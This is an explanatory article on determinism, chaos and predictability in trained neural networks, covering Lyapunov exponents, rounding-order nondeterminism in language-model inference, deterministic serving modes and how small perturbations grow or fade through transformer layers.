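# Determinism, chaos and predictability in trained neural networks

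## What do "deterministic", "chaotic" and "predictable" mean for a trained network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the desired ones many thousands of times, each time adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights normally stay the same, so the network is a fixed function, like x².

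A trained network gives the same output whenever it receives the same input and the computation is done in the same way. Yet the people who build and use networks often cannot predict the output, because a tiny change in the input, the arithmetic or the wording of a question can change the answer. Two training runs that differ only minutely also end at different weights, although the resulting networks often behave much alike. Mathematics had terms for such situations long before neural networks, but the terms are easy to confuse.

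### How a fixed function picks a label or writes a text

In a network that sorts photographs into classes, the last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The program then reports the class with the highest logit, a step called argmax. The margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits. If these are 7.1 and 3.0, changing one of them by 0.01 doesn't affect the label, but if they are 7.100 and 7.095, the same change can reverse their order and produce a different label. Most small changes in the logits therefore leave the label the same, but occasionally one leads to a completely different answer.

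A language model works the same way, except that its classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network takes a text and produces a logit for every token that could come next. The program chooses one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes this as a repeated map whose state is the entire text so far. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 runs of the network, and the input to each run includes all the tokens chosen before it.

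How the program chooses a token depends on a setting called the temperature, T. The program divides every logit by T, raises e to the power of each result and rescales the numbers so that they add up to one, which makes them probabilities. Suppose only two tokens compete, with logits 2 and 1. The first token gets a probability of 73% at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 99.995% at T = 0.1. As T approaches zero, the choice becomes the argmax, the token with the largest logit. This is called greedy decoding, and it involves no chance. At higher temperatures the program chooses at random, but software usually draws its random numbers from a deterministic generator that starts from a single number, the seed, and the same seed produces the same draws.

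### Four properties that need not go together

A system is deterministic if the same input and starting state always give the same result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) calls this "unique evolution", meaning that only one history can follow from a given state. It attributes much of the confusion about chaos to people equating determinism with predictability.

Bitwise reproducibility means that two runs of a program produce outputs that agree in every binary digit. A mathematically deterministic network can still lack this property, because the computer may round its intermediate sums differently from one run to the next. Stability under perturbation means that slightly different inputs or internal states lead to similar outputs. Predictability, in the sense that matters to a doctor or a judge, means that someone who cannot run the model can still say beforehand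 what it will do.

A system can have some of these properties without the others. A program that ignores its input and prints the ten-millionth decimal of pi is deterministic, reproducible and perfectly stable, but hardly anyone could predict the digit. Password hash functions are reproducible to the last bit, but their designers made them as unstable as possible, so changing one letter of the input scrambles the whole output. Nobody can reproduce a spin of a roulette wheel, but a casino can still forecast its yearly takings fairly well.

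A language model's output can be reproducible without being stable, as Jones (2026) shows in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*. Language models ordinarily generate text by feeding each chosen token back into the network. Jones instead fed back the average of the vectors that represent the tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The prompt stayed fixed, and each new average replaced the last one in the single position after it. Depending on the temperature and on a constant vector that Jones added to the network's internal state, this loop either settled into a repeating text or wandered without repeating. Jones ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, twice at each of 448 settings. When both runs used matrices of the same shape, they agreed in every bit at all 448 settings. Jones then changed only how the computations were grouped into batches, which alters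 the rounding. This changed the most probable tokens in 173 of the 192 wandering loops, but in only 7 of the 192 repeating ones.

So the wandering loops were exactly reproducible under fixed conditions but unstable, while most of the repeating loops kept the same text even though the last digits differed. This contrast depends on high-precision arithmetic. Jones found it with 64-bit numbers, but in a much coarser 16-bit format the two runs diverged within a step or two at almost every setting, including those with repeating loops.

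### Measuring how fast two paths separate

The standard measure of instability in a repeated process is the Lyapunov exponent. Take a rule f that turns each value into the next, and start two copies a tiny gap δ apart. One step multiplies the gap by roughly the steepness of f at that point, |f′(x)|, so n steps multiply it by n such factors. The Lyapunov exponent λ is the average of their logarithms over a long run:

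λ = (1/n) · [ln|f′(x₀)| + ln|f′(x₁)| + … + ln|f′(xₙ₋₁)|], for large n.

After n steps the gap is about δ·e^(λn), as long as it remains small. Neighbouring paths separate exponentially on average if λ is positive and draw together if it is negative. When the state consists of many numbers, the slope is replaced by the Jacobian, a table of derivatives showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The largest exponent is then the growth rate in the direction where gaps grow fastest.

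The logistic map, x → 4x(1−x) for x between 0 and 1, illustrates all of this. Starting from 0.2, it gives 0.64, 0.9216, 0.2890, 0.8219, 0.5854, 0.9708 and so on, without settling down. Each step multiplies a small gap between two values by roughly the size of the slope, 4 − 8x, so the growth is uneven. At 0.2 the slope is 2.4 and the gap more than doubles, while at 0.5854 the slope's size is only 0.68 and the gap shrinks by about a third.

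The average, however, has an exact value. If x = sin²(πφ), with φ between 0 and 1, then one step of the map doubles φ and drops the whole-number part, because 4·sin²(πφ)·cos²(πφ) equals sin²(2πφ). Gaps in φ double at each step, so λ is ln 2, or about 0.69. In binary, doubling shifts the digits one place to the left, so each step discards one digit of what an observer knew about the starting point.

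An initial gap of 10⁻¹⁰ thus grows to roughly 10⁻⁷ after ten steps, 10⁻⁴ after twenty and 0.1 after thirty. After about 33 steps it fills the whole range, and the forecast is useless. Measuring the start ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 3.3 steps, because 2 to the power 3.3 is about ten. Doubling the horizon to 66 steps would require a measurement accurate to 10⁻²⁰. Farid gives the general rule that a gap δ reaches size one after about ln(1/δ)/λ steps. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found the same sensitivity in 1963 in a three-variable model of air convection, and it limits how far ahead the weather can be forecast, however good the instruments become.

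Chaos requires both exponential growth in the gaps between nearby states and something that folds the paths back into a limited space, as the logistic map does when it bends the interval from 0 to 1 into an arch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives x → 1.1x as an example of growth without chaos. Gaps grow by 10% a step, so the exponent is positive, but the values just climb and are easy to predict. Mathematicians and scientists have not agreed on one definition of chaos, and every common candidate has counterexamples. A workable definition is that a process is chaotic if it is deterministic and bounded and if nearby states separate exponentially on average.

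### One path and the average of many

Nobody who knows the start of the logistic map to ten decimals can say whether the thousandth value will lie above one half. The same person can say a good deal about the thousand values together. For almost every starting point, the sequence spends about 20% of its time below 0.1 and another 20% above 0.9, but only about 6% in the equally wide band from 0.45 to 0.55, and its long-run mean is 0.5. (There are exceptions: a sequence that starts at exactly 0.75 stays there for ever.)

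Weather and climate are related in the same way. A forecaster can describe a typical July but cannot say which days next July will be rainy. Useful forecasts for single days are still possible despite chaos. Meteorologists run their model many times from slightly different starting conditions and report the share of runs in which it rains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly calls it a myth that chaotic systems are unpredictable.

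These averages describe one particular system, though, and a small change to that system can make them wrong. If the 4 in the logistic map becomes 3.83, the sequence settles into a cycle of three values and the old percentages no longer apply. Similarly, a record of how often a network was right describes only that network on that kind of input.

For a network, the counterpart of climate is a figure such as accuracy over thousands of questions. Jones tested whether instability is associated with wrong answers, using 4,000 multiplications of two-digit numbers and a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In ordinary sampled text, the model scored 7.1 percentage points lower on prompts for which the feedback loop was chaotic. After Jones adjusted for problem difficulty, the gap nearly disappeared (+0.15 points, 95% interval −1.4 to 1.7). In this task at least, the loop's instability gave no information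 about the model's accuracy beyond what problem difficulty already gave.

### Where the word "chaos" applies

One pass through a network is too short to have a long-run average rate of separation. It has a fixed number of layers, between 6 and about 100 in the language models that Farid considers, and each layer applies a different rule because it has its own weights. One can still multiply the layers' Jacobians and compute an average growth rate per layer, which is called a finite-time Lyapunov exponent and measures sensitivity. *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (Storm, Linander and colleagues, 2023) did this for small image classifiers and found that the exponent is high for inputs near the borders between classes and low or negative for inputs well inside them. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "chaotic regime"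 for cases where rounding errors dominate the change in a language model's output, but its measurements were made within single passes, so "sensitive" describes them better.

Text generation applies a rule repeatedly, so it makes sense to ask whether it is chaotic. Strictly, that depends on what the loop feeds back into the network. Jones's loop feeds back a continuous blend. Its states stay within a bounded region, and at many settings its measured exponents are positive, which meets the working definition about as well as a finite computation can. Greedy decoding feeds back a whole token. If the loop feeds back a single token after a fixed prompt, it has only as many states as the vocabulary has entries, so it must eventually repeat and therefore cannot be chaotic.

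Ordinary generation lies between these cases, because the text keeps growing and the full state never recurs. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) compared greedy runs of a small reasoning model from almost identical starting states. Most pairs wrote the same tokens for a while, then separated in a jump at the first token that differed. Jaca and colleagues prefer to measure the number of tokens before that point, called the first-divergence time, because the jumps prevent a robust estimate of an overall Lyapunov exponent. Farid also lists that exponent as unmeasured for ordinary generation. Generated text can reasonably be called chaotic if the word means sensitive, bounded behaviour, but no one has measured a positive overall exponent for it.

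Training also applies a rule repeatedly. At each step, the algorithm computes the derivative of the error with respect to each weight, multiplies it by a small number called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from that weight. A fixed seed fixes the order of the training examples, which makes every step deterministic. Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf apply Lyapunov exponents to this process in *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD*. They use "chaotic" to mean only that training is sensitive to the starting weights, and note in a footnote that a more rigorous definition would also require boundedness. Because training stops after a finite number of steps and engineers often change the learning rate along the way, the exponents describe a stretch of training rather than a long-run limit.

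### Two maps

Determinism, stability and predictability can each refer to two different maps. The first goes from an input to an output while the weights stay fixed. For a language model, it includes the repeated runs that produce a whole answer. This map matters to people affected by the network's outputs, such as a patient or a defendant. The second goes from starting weights to trained weights, given the data and the seed. It matters to anyone who retrains a network and hopes to get the same result.

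A small change in training can lead to very different weights, but the finished network may still behave the same, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two neurons within a layer, along with all their connections, rearranges many of the weights but leaves every output the same up to rounding. The distance between two sets of trained weights is therefore a poor guide to how differently the networks will answer, which can only be determined by comparing their outputs.

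## Why can the same model answer the same input differently?

A hosted language model can return different texts for the same prompt even when its weights haven't changed and it runs at temperature 0, where it always takes the highest-scoring token. The main reason is that the hardware adds up numbers in a different order from one request to the next, depending on how busy the server is.

### Rounding depends on the order of addition

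Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. In a format with three decimal digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes out as 1250 because the exact sum, 1253.4, has to be rounded. Each addition can lose digits, and the loss depends on the size of the running total, so the order of addition can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. On a computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the first sum is rounded, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. He also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to the correct answer of zero.

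Language models use short number formats to save memory and time, which makes the problem worse. The most common is BF16, a 16-bit format with only 7 binary digits after the leading one, compared with 23 in the 32-bit format FP32. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the two small numbers come first, they make 0.0043, which is just over half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If the 1 comes earlier, each small number is too small to change the total on its own, so the result is exactly 1. In FP32 both orders give the same result. A network adds up thousands of products to compute almost every number in a layer, so there are many chances for the rounding to differ.

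### Why the order changes between requests

A graphics processor (GPU) runs thousands of calculations in parallel, but the order in which they finish normally doesn't affect the text a language model generates. It changes the order of addition only if the software uses an operation called an atomic add, in which each processor adds its part to a shared total as soon as it is ready. Language models normally use no atomic adds when generating text. Thinking Machines Lab therefore rejects the usual explanation that answers differ because of finishing order, quoting Yuan and colleagues as an example of it. In the lab's test, a GPU multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times and produced the same bits every time.

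Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found the same for whole models in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026). Cankaya ran standard software on several types of GPU. Repeated runs agreed in every bit as long as the GPU type, software, number format, division of work among GPUs and number of requests processed together stayed the same. The usual explanation was right only for some models with weights compressed to integers, for which one piece of software used atomic adds.

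An ordinary server collects waiting requests into a batch and runs the network once for all of them, and the batch size varies as some requests finish and others arrive. The GPU programs that carry out each operation, called kernels, divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes to keep the whole chip busy. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a chip that has two processors and a row of four numbers to add. If the row is alone in the batch, one processor computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and the kernel then adds the two results. If there are four rows, each processor can take whole rows and add a, b, c and d from left to right, which can round differently from the first method.

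Other users' requests affect the output, but only through their number and length. In Cankaya's experiments, changing the words in neighbouring requests never altered the output. The server is deterministic given the complete list of requests and how they were grouped, but a single user can't predict the output because they don't know what else the server is processing.

The change in rounding shifts the logits slightly, which usually matters only when the two most likely tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different hardware set-up, with the same prompt and preceding text, "have" was ahead with 46.65% to 46.64% for "know". From then on the model was continuing a different text, so the rest of the two answers could differ more.

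To measure how often a model's answers to the same prompt differ, Horace He sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The other differences arose later in the text, at points where the most likely tokens had nearly equal probabilities.

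### How much the answers differ

Most of these differences are in wording. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, always with greedy decoding. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed with the load on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the numbers were 484 and 16. Neither model's overall accuracy changed by more than about 0.3 percentage points, because some answers went from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Someone comparing models on this test could therefore ignore the effect, even though it can change the answer a student gets to a particular question.

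The effect is larger on small tests and for models that write out long chains of reasoning. Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, two of them trained to reason at length. They ran each model in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, under greedy decoding. AIME'24 has 30 competition problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

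| Model | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP16 | MATH500, FP32 | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

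On AIME'24, which has only 30 problems, 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems. On MATH500, a larger test, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point. Its individual answers were much less stable than its scores. In BF16, over 90% of its MATH500 answers differed in at least one place between set-ups, compared with 2.2% in FP32. On AIME'24, the length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. Yuan and colleagues tested no model with more than 70 billion weights, so the effects may differ in size in the largest models.

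Averaging over random samples reduces the variation between set-ups but doesn't remove it. When Yuan and colleagues averaged 16 random samples per AIME problem, the BF16 scores of the two reasoning models still varied by 1.5 to 1.7 points between set-ups. With 64 samples, the variation was below 0.9 points for every model. They recommend that researchers either average many samples and report error bars, or use FP32 if they can do only one greedy run. FP32 roughly doubles both memory use and running time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits but converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between set-ups when they used it.

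### Fixing the order, and what it costs

Higher precision makes the rounding errors smaller, but the order of addition can still change. A batch-invariant kernel instead always adds up a request's numbers in the same order, however many other requests are in the batch. He's team wrote such kernels for the three kinds of language-model operation that involve long sums. The hardest was attention, in which the network combines information from all the earlier tokens. A standard kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250 in one batch and into a different number of groups in the next. The batch-invariant version always uses groups of 256, so it gets three full groups and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

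A kernel with a fixed order of operations is slower because it cannot use the fastest method for each batch size. In Horace He's test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. He had made little effort to optimise the kernels.

The two leading open-source programs for serving language models, vLLM and SGLang, now both have deterministic modes. The SGLang team built on He's kernels, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. vLLM's mode runs on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware, though its documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still describes it as a beta version. In Xin and colleagues' tests in November 2026, SGLang took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token in deterministic mode as in standard mode,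 and vLLM took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. The largest slowdowns occurred on overloaded servers, where the queue of requests kept growing.

Several groups have found faster methods. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels already add in a fixed order, and that results vary because the server's rules switch between kernels as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the few values on which those rules depend, and typically took 1.01 to 1.22 times as long as the standard software. Zhao and colleagues' CoRun keeps the standard kernels but always gives them a batch of the same size, filling empty places with dummy tokens. For one large model, a step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 32.6 with CoRun and 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels. CoRun works well on a busy server but wastes most of the computation on a quiet one.

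*LLM-42* (2026) aims to keep requests that need deterministic answers from slowing down the rest of their batch. Even one such request makes all the others wait for the slow kernels, and in one test this cut the server's output by 56%. The system generates text quickly for every request, checks only those that need determinism with a fixed order of addition, and goes back to redo any tokens that don't match.

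The Chinese company DeepSeek uses batch-invariant kernels to both train and run its models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), they add negligible overhead when generating text. One attention kernel handles a whole sequence on a single processor and another spreads the sequence over several, but both add numbers in the same order, so the software can switch between them without changing the result.

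### What a deterministic mode does not cover

A fixed order for every batch size is not quite enough, because servers may also process a long prompt in one piece or several, or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same words. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore propose a stricter definition in *Vosti*. For a fixed model and set-up, the same prompt and the same starting state of the random-number generator must give exactly the same logits at every position, however the server handles the request.

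Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang against this definition, using two attention kernels for each program. With Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM passed every comparison with both kernels, but SGLang passed with only one. With the other kernel, only 3 of 384 pairs of SGLang's logits matched between reading a text and generating it. With Gemma3-4B, all four combinations of program and kernel failed on every kind of variation, including batch size. vLLM's list of tested models includes a Gemma 2 model but no Gemma 3 model, so a user needs to check a deterministic mode for each model separately. Qin and colleagues' own system matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they proved mathematically that its scheduling and storage preserve the logits. However, it was slower than the standard modes of both programs.

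These guarantees also apply to only one installation. Zhao and colleagues exclude other hardware types, kernel versions, number formats and ways of dividing the model among GPUs. Customers of a hosted service usually control none of these. The provider may also replace the model without changing its name, as Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic CHAOS*. They cite OpenAI's documentation from 2024, in which the company offered a seed setting and a code identifying the system behind each answer, but promised only "mostly consistent" results.

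In some designs, a request's output depends on the other requests in the same batch, even in exact arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. If the software limits how many tokens each expert accepts from a batch, other people's requests can fill an expert that a token would otherwise have used, and fixing the order of addition doesn't prevent this. Without such a limit, these models pose no special difficulty. Detent was batch-invariant on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and vLLM lists several such models as tested. Some 8-bit formats raise a similar problem because the software scales the numbers according to the whole batch.

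The guarantee also doesn't cover tools. If a model searches the web or checks the time, the result becomes part of its input, and that result may be different tomorrow.

### Is determinism worth having?

Engineers want reproducible answers so that when an answer changes after they edit the software, they can tell whether the edit caused it. Auditors could also check a company's claim about which model produced an answer by running the model again. Cankaya argues that this doesn't require slow kernels. If the company records the batch size at each step along with its hardware and software, an auditor can reproduce the original rounding exactly. Such records would settle a dispute about a past answer, but two customers who send the same input could still get different answers.

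Reinforcement learning provides the strongest experimental evidence that small rounding differences can matter. A model writes answers, a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Usually one program generates the answers and another computes the adjustments. Because the two round differently, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Xin and colleagues repeated a training recipe already known to be fragile. With standard software, the average reward fell from 0.73 at step 299 to 0.44 at step 500, and accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped from 29.2% to 8.5%. When the two programs' results matched bit for bit, training remained stable and the reward reached 0.84. Horace He saw a similar collapse in another experiment, where either exact agreement or a statistical correction for the mismatch prevented it.

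Joshi and colleagues accept that deterministic modes are indispensable for debugging and for this kind of training, but they object to making determinism the normal way to run and test models. They argue that a language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, so a single fixed answer hides both the model's uncertainty and its rare failures. This matters most for safety tests. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one of every 1,000 random samples. Repeated greedy runs would probably never produce that answer, whereas 3,000 random samples would have a 95% chance of including it at least once.

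The argument is convincing against testing models with one greedy answer, but much weaker against deterministic servers, because they can also sample at random. vLLM's example of its batch-invariant mode uses a temperature of 0.7 and a fixed seed. A tester can run 3,000 different seeds, find the one that produces the dangerous answer and reproduce it exactly. Rounding differences are a poor substitute for such sampling because they rarely change a token unless two candidates are almost tied.

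Joshi and colleagues' main experiment also concerns the method of choosing an answer, not the server. They tested 17 models on four standard language tasks, using the original wording and three reworded versions with the same correct answers. For almost every model and task, a majority vote among ten random samples was more robust to rewording than a single greedy answer. A deterministic server could run the same vote by using ten different seeds.

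In the experiment, the accuracy of Claude, Anthropic's model, was 18% to 21% lower on the altered questions than on the originals with greedy decoding, and 9% to 15% lower with the vote. Both sides can therefore accept that batch-invariant kernels can ensure a question in one wording always gets the same answer, but do not help keep the answer the same when the wording changes.

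## How does a small change grow or fade in one pass through the network?

Rounding, sensor noise or a speck of dust on a camera lens slightly changes the numbers in a network. Whether the answer changes depends on how much the layers enlarge or shrink that difference before it reaches the logits, and on the size of the margin there.

### Order and chaos in random networks

Physicists first worked out how small changes grow or fade in networks with random weights, which are easier to analyse than trained ones. Jaca and colleagues trace the work back to 1988, when Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers studied random networks whose neurons feed back into one another. As the connections get stronger, these networks switch from settling down to fluctuating chaotically. In 2016, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues found a similar transition in networks that pass a signal through one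 layer after another (*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*).

In their model, every layer has N neurons. Each neuron receives a total input h from the layer before and sends on φ(h), where φ is a nonlinear function such as tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The weights are random, with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N. Suppose that a small change adds u to a neuron's input. Its output then changes by about φ′(h)·u, where φ′ is the slope of φ. The next layer adds up many such changes with random positive and negative weights, so the cross terms cancel on average and only the squares remain. Each layer therefore multiplies the squared length of the change by

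χ = σ_w² · E[φ′(z)²],

where z is the input of a typical neuron and E stands for the average over neurons. The typical size of these inputs often settles within about four layers, so χ is nearly the same from then on.

If χ is below 1, small differences between inputs shrink and the network is in its ordered phase. If χ is above 1, they grow and the network is in its chaotic phase. Stronger weights increase χ, but they also push more neurons into the flat ends of tanh, where a change in a neuron's input has little effect on its output.

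In a deep network, even a χ slightly above 1 can push two inputs far apart. At χ = 1.1, 50 layers multiply the squared distance between them by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, and the distance itself by about 11. At χ = 0.9, 50 layers reduce the distance to about 7% of its original size. The average growth rate of the distance is ½ ln χ per layer, which corresponds to a Lyapunov exponent. The growth eventually levels off because tanh keeps every output between −1 and 1. Poole and colleagues call this behaviour "transient chaos" because the network has a finite number of layers.

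Stretching is also useful. When Poole and colleagues passed a circle of inputs through random networks in the chaotic phase, it became a tangled curve whose total curvature grew exponentially with depth. A deep network can therefore represent much more complicated functions than a shallow one of similar size. A classifier needs some of this sensitivity to give different answers to inputs that look alike, such as a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 8.

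### Why training starts near the boundary

The same factor, χ, affects how well a network can learn. During training, the algorithm passes derivatives of the error back from the last layer to the first to work out how to adjust each weight. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Deep Information Propagation* (2016) that each layer multiplies the average squared size of these derivatives by χ. If χ is well below 1, the derivatives are close to zero by the time they reach the early layers, so those layers hardly learn. If χ is well above 1, the derivatives become very large and training is unstable. Engineers therefore choose starting weights that put χ close to 1.

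Schoenholz and colleagues also predicted how deep a network can be and still train. In the ordered phase, the difference between two inputs fades over a characteristic depth of −1/ln χ layers. They trained networks with 10 to 300 layers on handwritten digits and small photographs, and found that training worked up to about six times this depth. For χ = 0.9, the characteristic depth is 9.5 layers, so the limit is about 57 layers. For χ = 0.99, the limit is about 600.

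The theory describes very wide, fully connected, untrained networks with bounded activation functions such as tanh. Training makes the weights depend on the data and on one another, so a network that starts at χ = 1 may not stay there.

Most modern networks also contain residual connections, which the basic theory leaves out. A residual connection adds a block's output to its input, so x becomes x + F(x) instead of F(x). According to earlier research summarised by Jaca and colleagues, this makes a small change grow or fade polynomially, which is much slower than exponentially.

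As a simplified example, suppose that each block rescales its input to length 1 and then adds a random vector of length 1 to the running total. After l blocks, the squared length of the total is about l, so the rescaling divides the square of any small change by l. If the next block neither stretches nor shrinks the rescaled change, it multiplies the squared change in the total by 1 + 1/l. Over 50 blocks, the squared change grows by a factor of 51. If every block doubled the squared change instead, it would grow by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

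### Stretching and shrinking in trained transformers

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The network normalises the input to each block, and a residual connection runs around each block. Jaca and colleagues calculated how each of these parts affects a small change, using the 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model whose generated text they also studied. They got qualitatively the same results with Phi-4-mini-instruct, which has 3.8 billion weights.

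The feed-forward blocks mostly stretch changes. In every layer, changes along the most sensitive direction grew. The average squared stretch over all directions, the counterpart of χ, was above 1 in all but the first few layers. Both the largest stretch and this average rose towards the end of the network. Jaca and colleagues predicted the average quite closely from the sizes of the weights and the activity of the neurons, using a formula similar to the one for χ. The main errors were in the second and third layers. So methods developed for random networks still work fairly well for this part of a trained one.

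Attention can also enlarge a small change. An attention block computes a weighted average of vectors from the current token and earlier ones, so a small change can affect both the vectors and the weights. Averaging cannot produce a change larger than the largest one at any single token, so any growth through the vectors must come from the matrices that multiply them.

Softmax, the function that also turns logits into probabilities, converts scores into the weights in the average. It can pass on at most half of a change in the scores. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proved this limit and measured values as high as 0.4999 in GPT-2, an older language model. But each score is a product of two token vectors, so larger vectors make it more sensitive. Jaca and colleagues found that attention as a whole could enlarge a change in every layer. The maximum enlargement over the whole text grew roughly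 with the square root of the number of tokens, since a change to one early token can affect every later one.

Normalisation works against this growth. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. For the vector (3, 4) that is about 3.5. Doubling the vector leaves the normalised version exactly as it was, while a small change at right angles to it shrinks by a factor of 3.5. Normalisation therefore removes any change that only lengthens or shortens the vector, and it reduces other changes whenever the root mean square is above 1. (Below 1, it enlarges them.)

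The residual connection bypasses both the normalisation and the block, so it carries the whole change forward, including the part that normalisation removed from the block's input. A change can therefore persist through many layers even though each block receives an input of limited size.

Jaca and colleagues made small changes to a token's vector and followed them through all the layers. The changes grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle and shrank in the last layers. In the middle of the network, the size of the resulting change was almost exactly proportional to the size of the original one, with a fitted exponent of 0.993 ± 0.007. This did not hold for very small changes, because the resulting change stopped shrinking at about 0.0005, which is the spacing between neighbouring numbers from 0.5 to 1 in the model's 16-bit format.

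The direction of a change matters as well as its size. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, calculated the Jacobian of every layer in three larger models and multiplied each model's Jacobians together. In Llama 3.1 8B, each token's vector has 4,096 entries, but the effect of a small change at the first layer was concentrated in about seven directions by the last layer. In OLMo 3 7B, the number of directions fell from about 326 before training to about 42 afterwards, so training produces much of this concentration.

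Fernando and Guitchounts write that only about seven input directions "survive", though the others may just be much weaker, because their measure gives more weight to directions with larger effects. Random noise is still probably far less harmful than the worst possible change. If seven directions mattered equally and the rest not at all, a random change would have about √(7/4096), or 1/24, of the effect of an equally large change along one of the seven.

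Jaca and colleagues see a parallel between these results and their own profile of growth, plateau and late shrinking. In Llama, however, the middle layers contracted the most, with only 17% to 30% of their characteristic directions expanding, and the late layers expanded more strongly again. The two groups studied different models, and one followed the size of actual changes while the other analysed each layer separately. Neither profile can yet count as typical of transformers.

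### Does normalisation keep networks near the boundary?

Trained networks may end up near the boundary between order and chaos, where stretching and shrinking balance. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (Tomihari and Karakida, 2025) examines this possibility in networks that apply the same attention layer repeatedly. Because the rule is the same at every step, the Lyapunov exponent has its usual meaning in these networks.

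They trained many such networks to solve Sudoku puzzles, with different step sizes and weight sizes. In networks with normalisation, the exponents clustered around zero, and only these networks reached high accuracy. A design that mathematically guarantees convergence had negative exponents and lower accuracy. In the successful networks, the largest exponent was about 0.1, which is slightly chaotic. At that rate, a small difference grows by about 10% per repetition, or fivefold over the 16 repetitions used in training.

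Tomihari and Karakida measured similar exponents on an image task and a language task. But their networks had no feed-forward blocks and no information about token order, and they reused one layer where a standard transformer has many different ones. The results show that normalisation can hold a network near the boundary and that accurate networks tended to be there, but not that being there makes a network accurate or that large language models are in the same state.

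### Changes as small as the rounding error

For extremely small changes, the limited precision of computer arithmetic matters more than the derivatives. Islam and colleagues studied such changes in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, mostly using 32-bit numbers. They altered the vectors that represent the prompt and measured the effect on the final internal vector, from which the model computes its logits. They describe three regimes:

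- **Constant:** the change is so small that it disappears in rounding, and the output is identical in every bit.
- **Chaotic:** the change survives, but differences in rounding dominate its effect.
- **Signal-dominated:** the change is large enough for the output to follow the network's actual derivatives.

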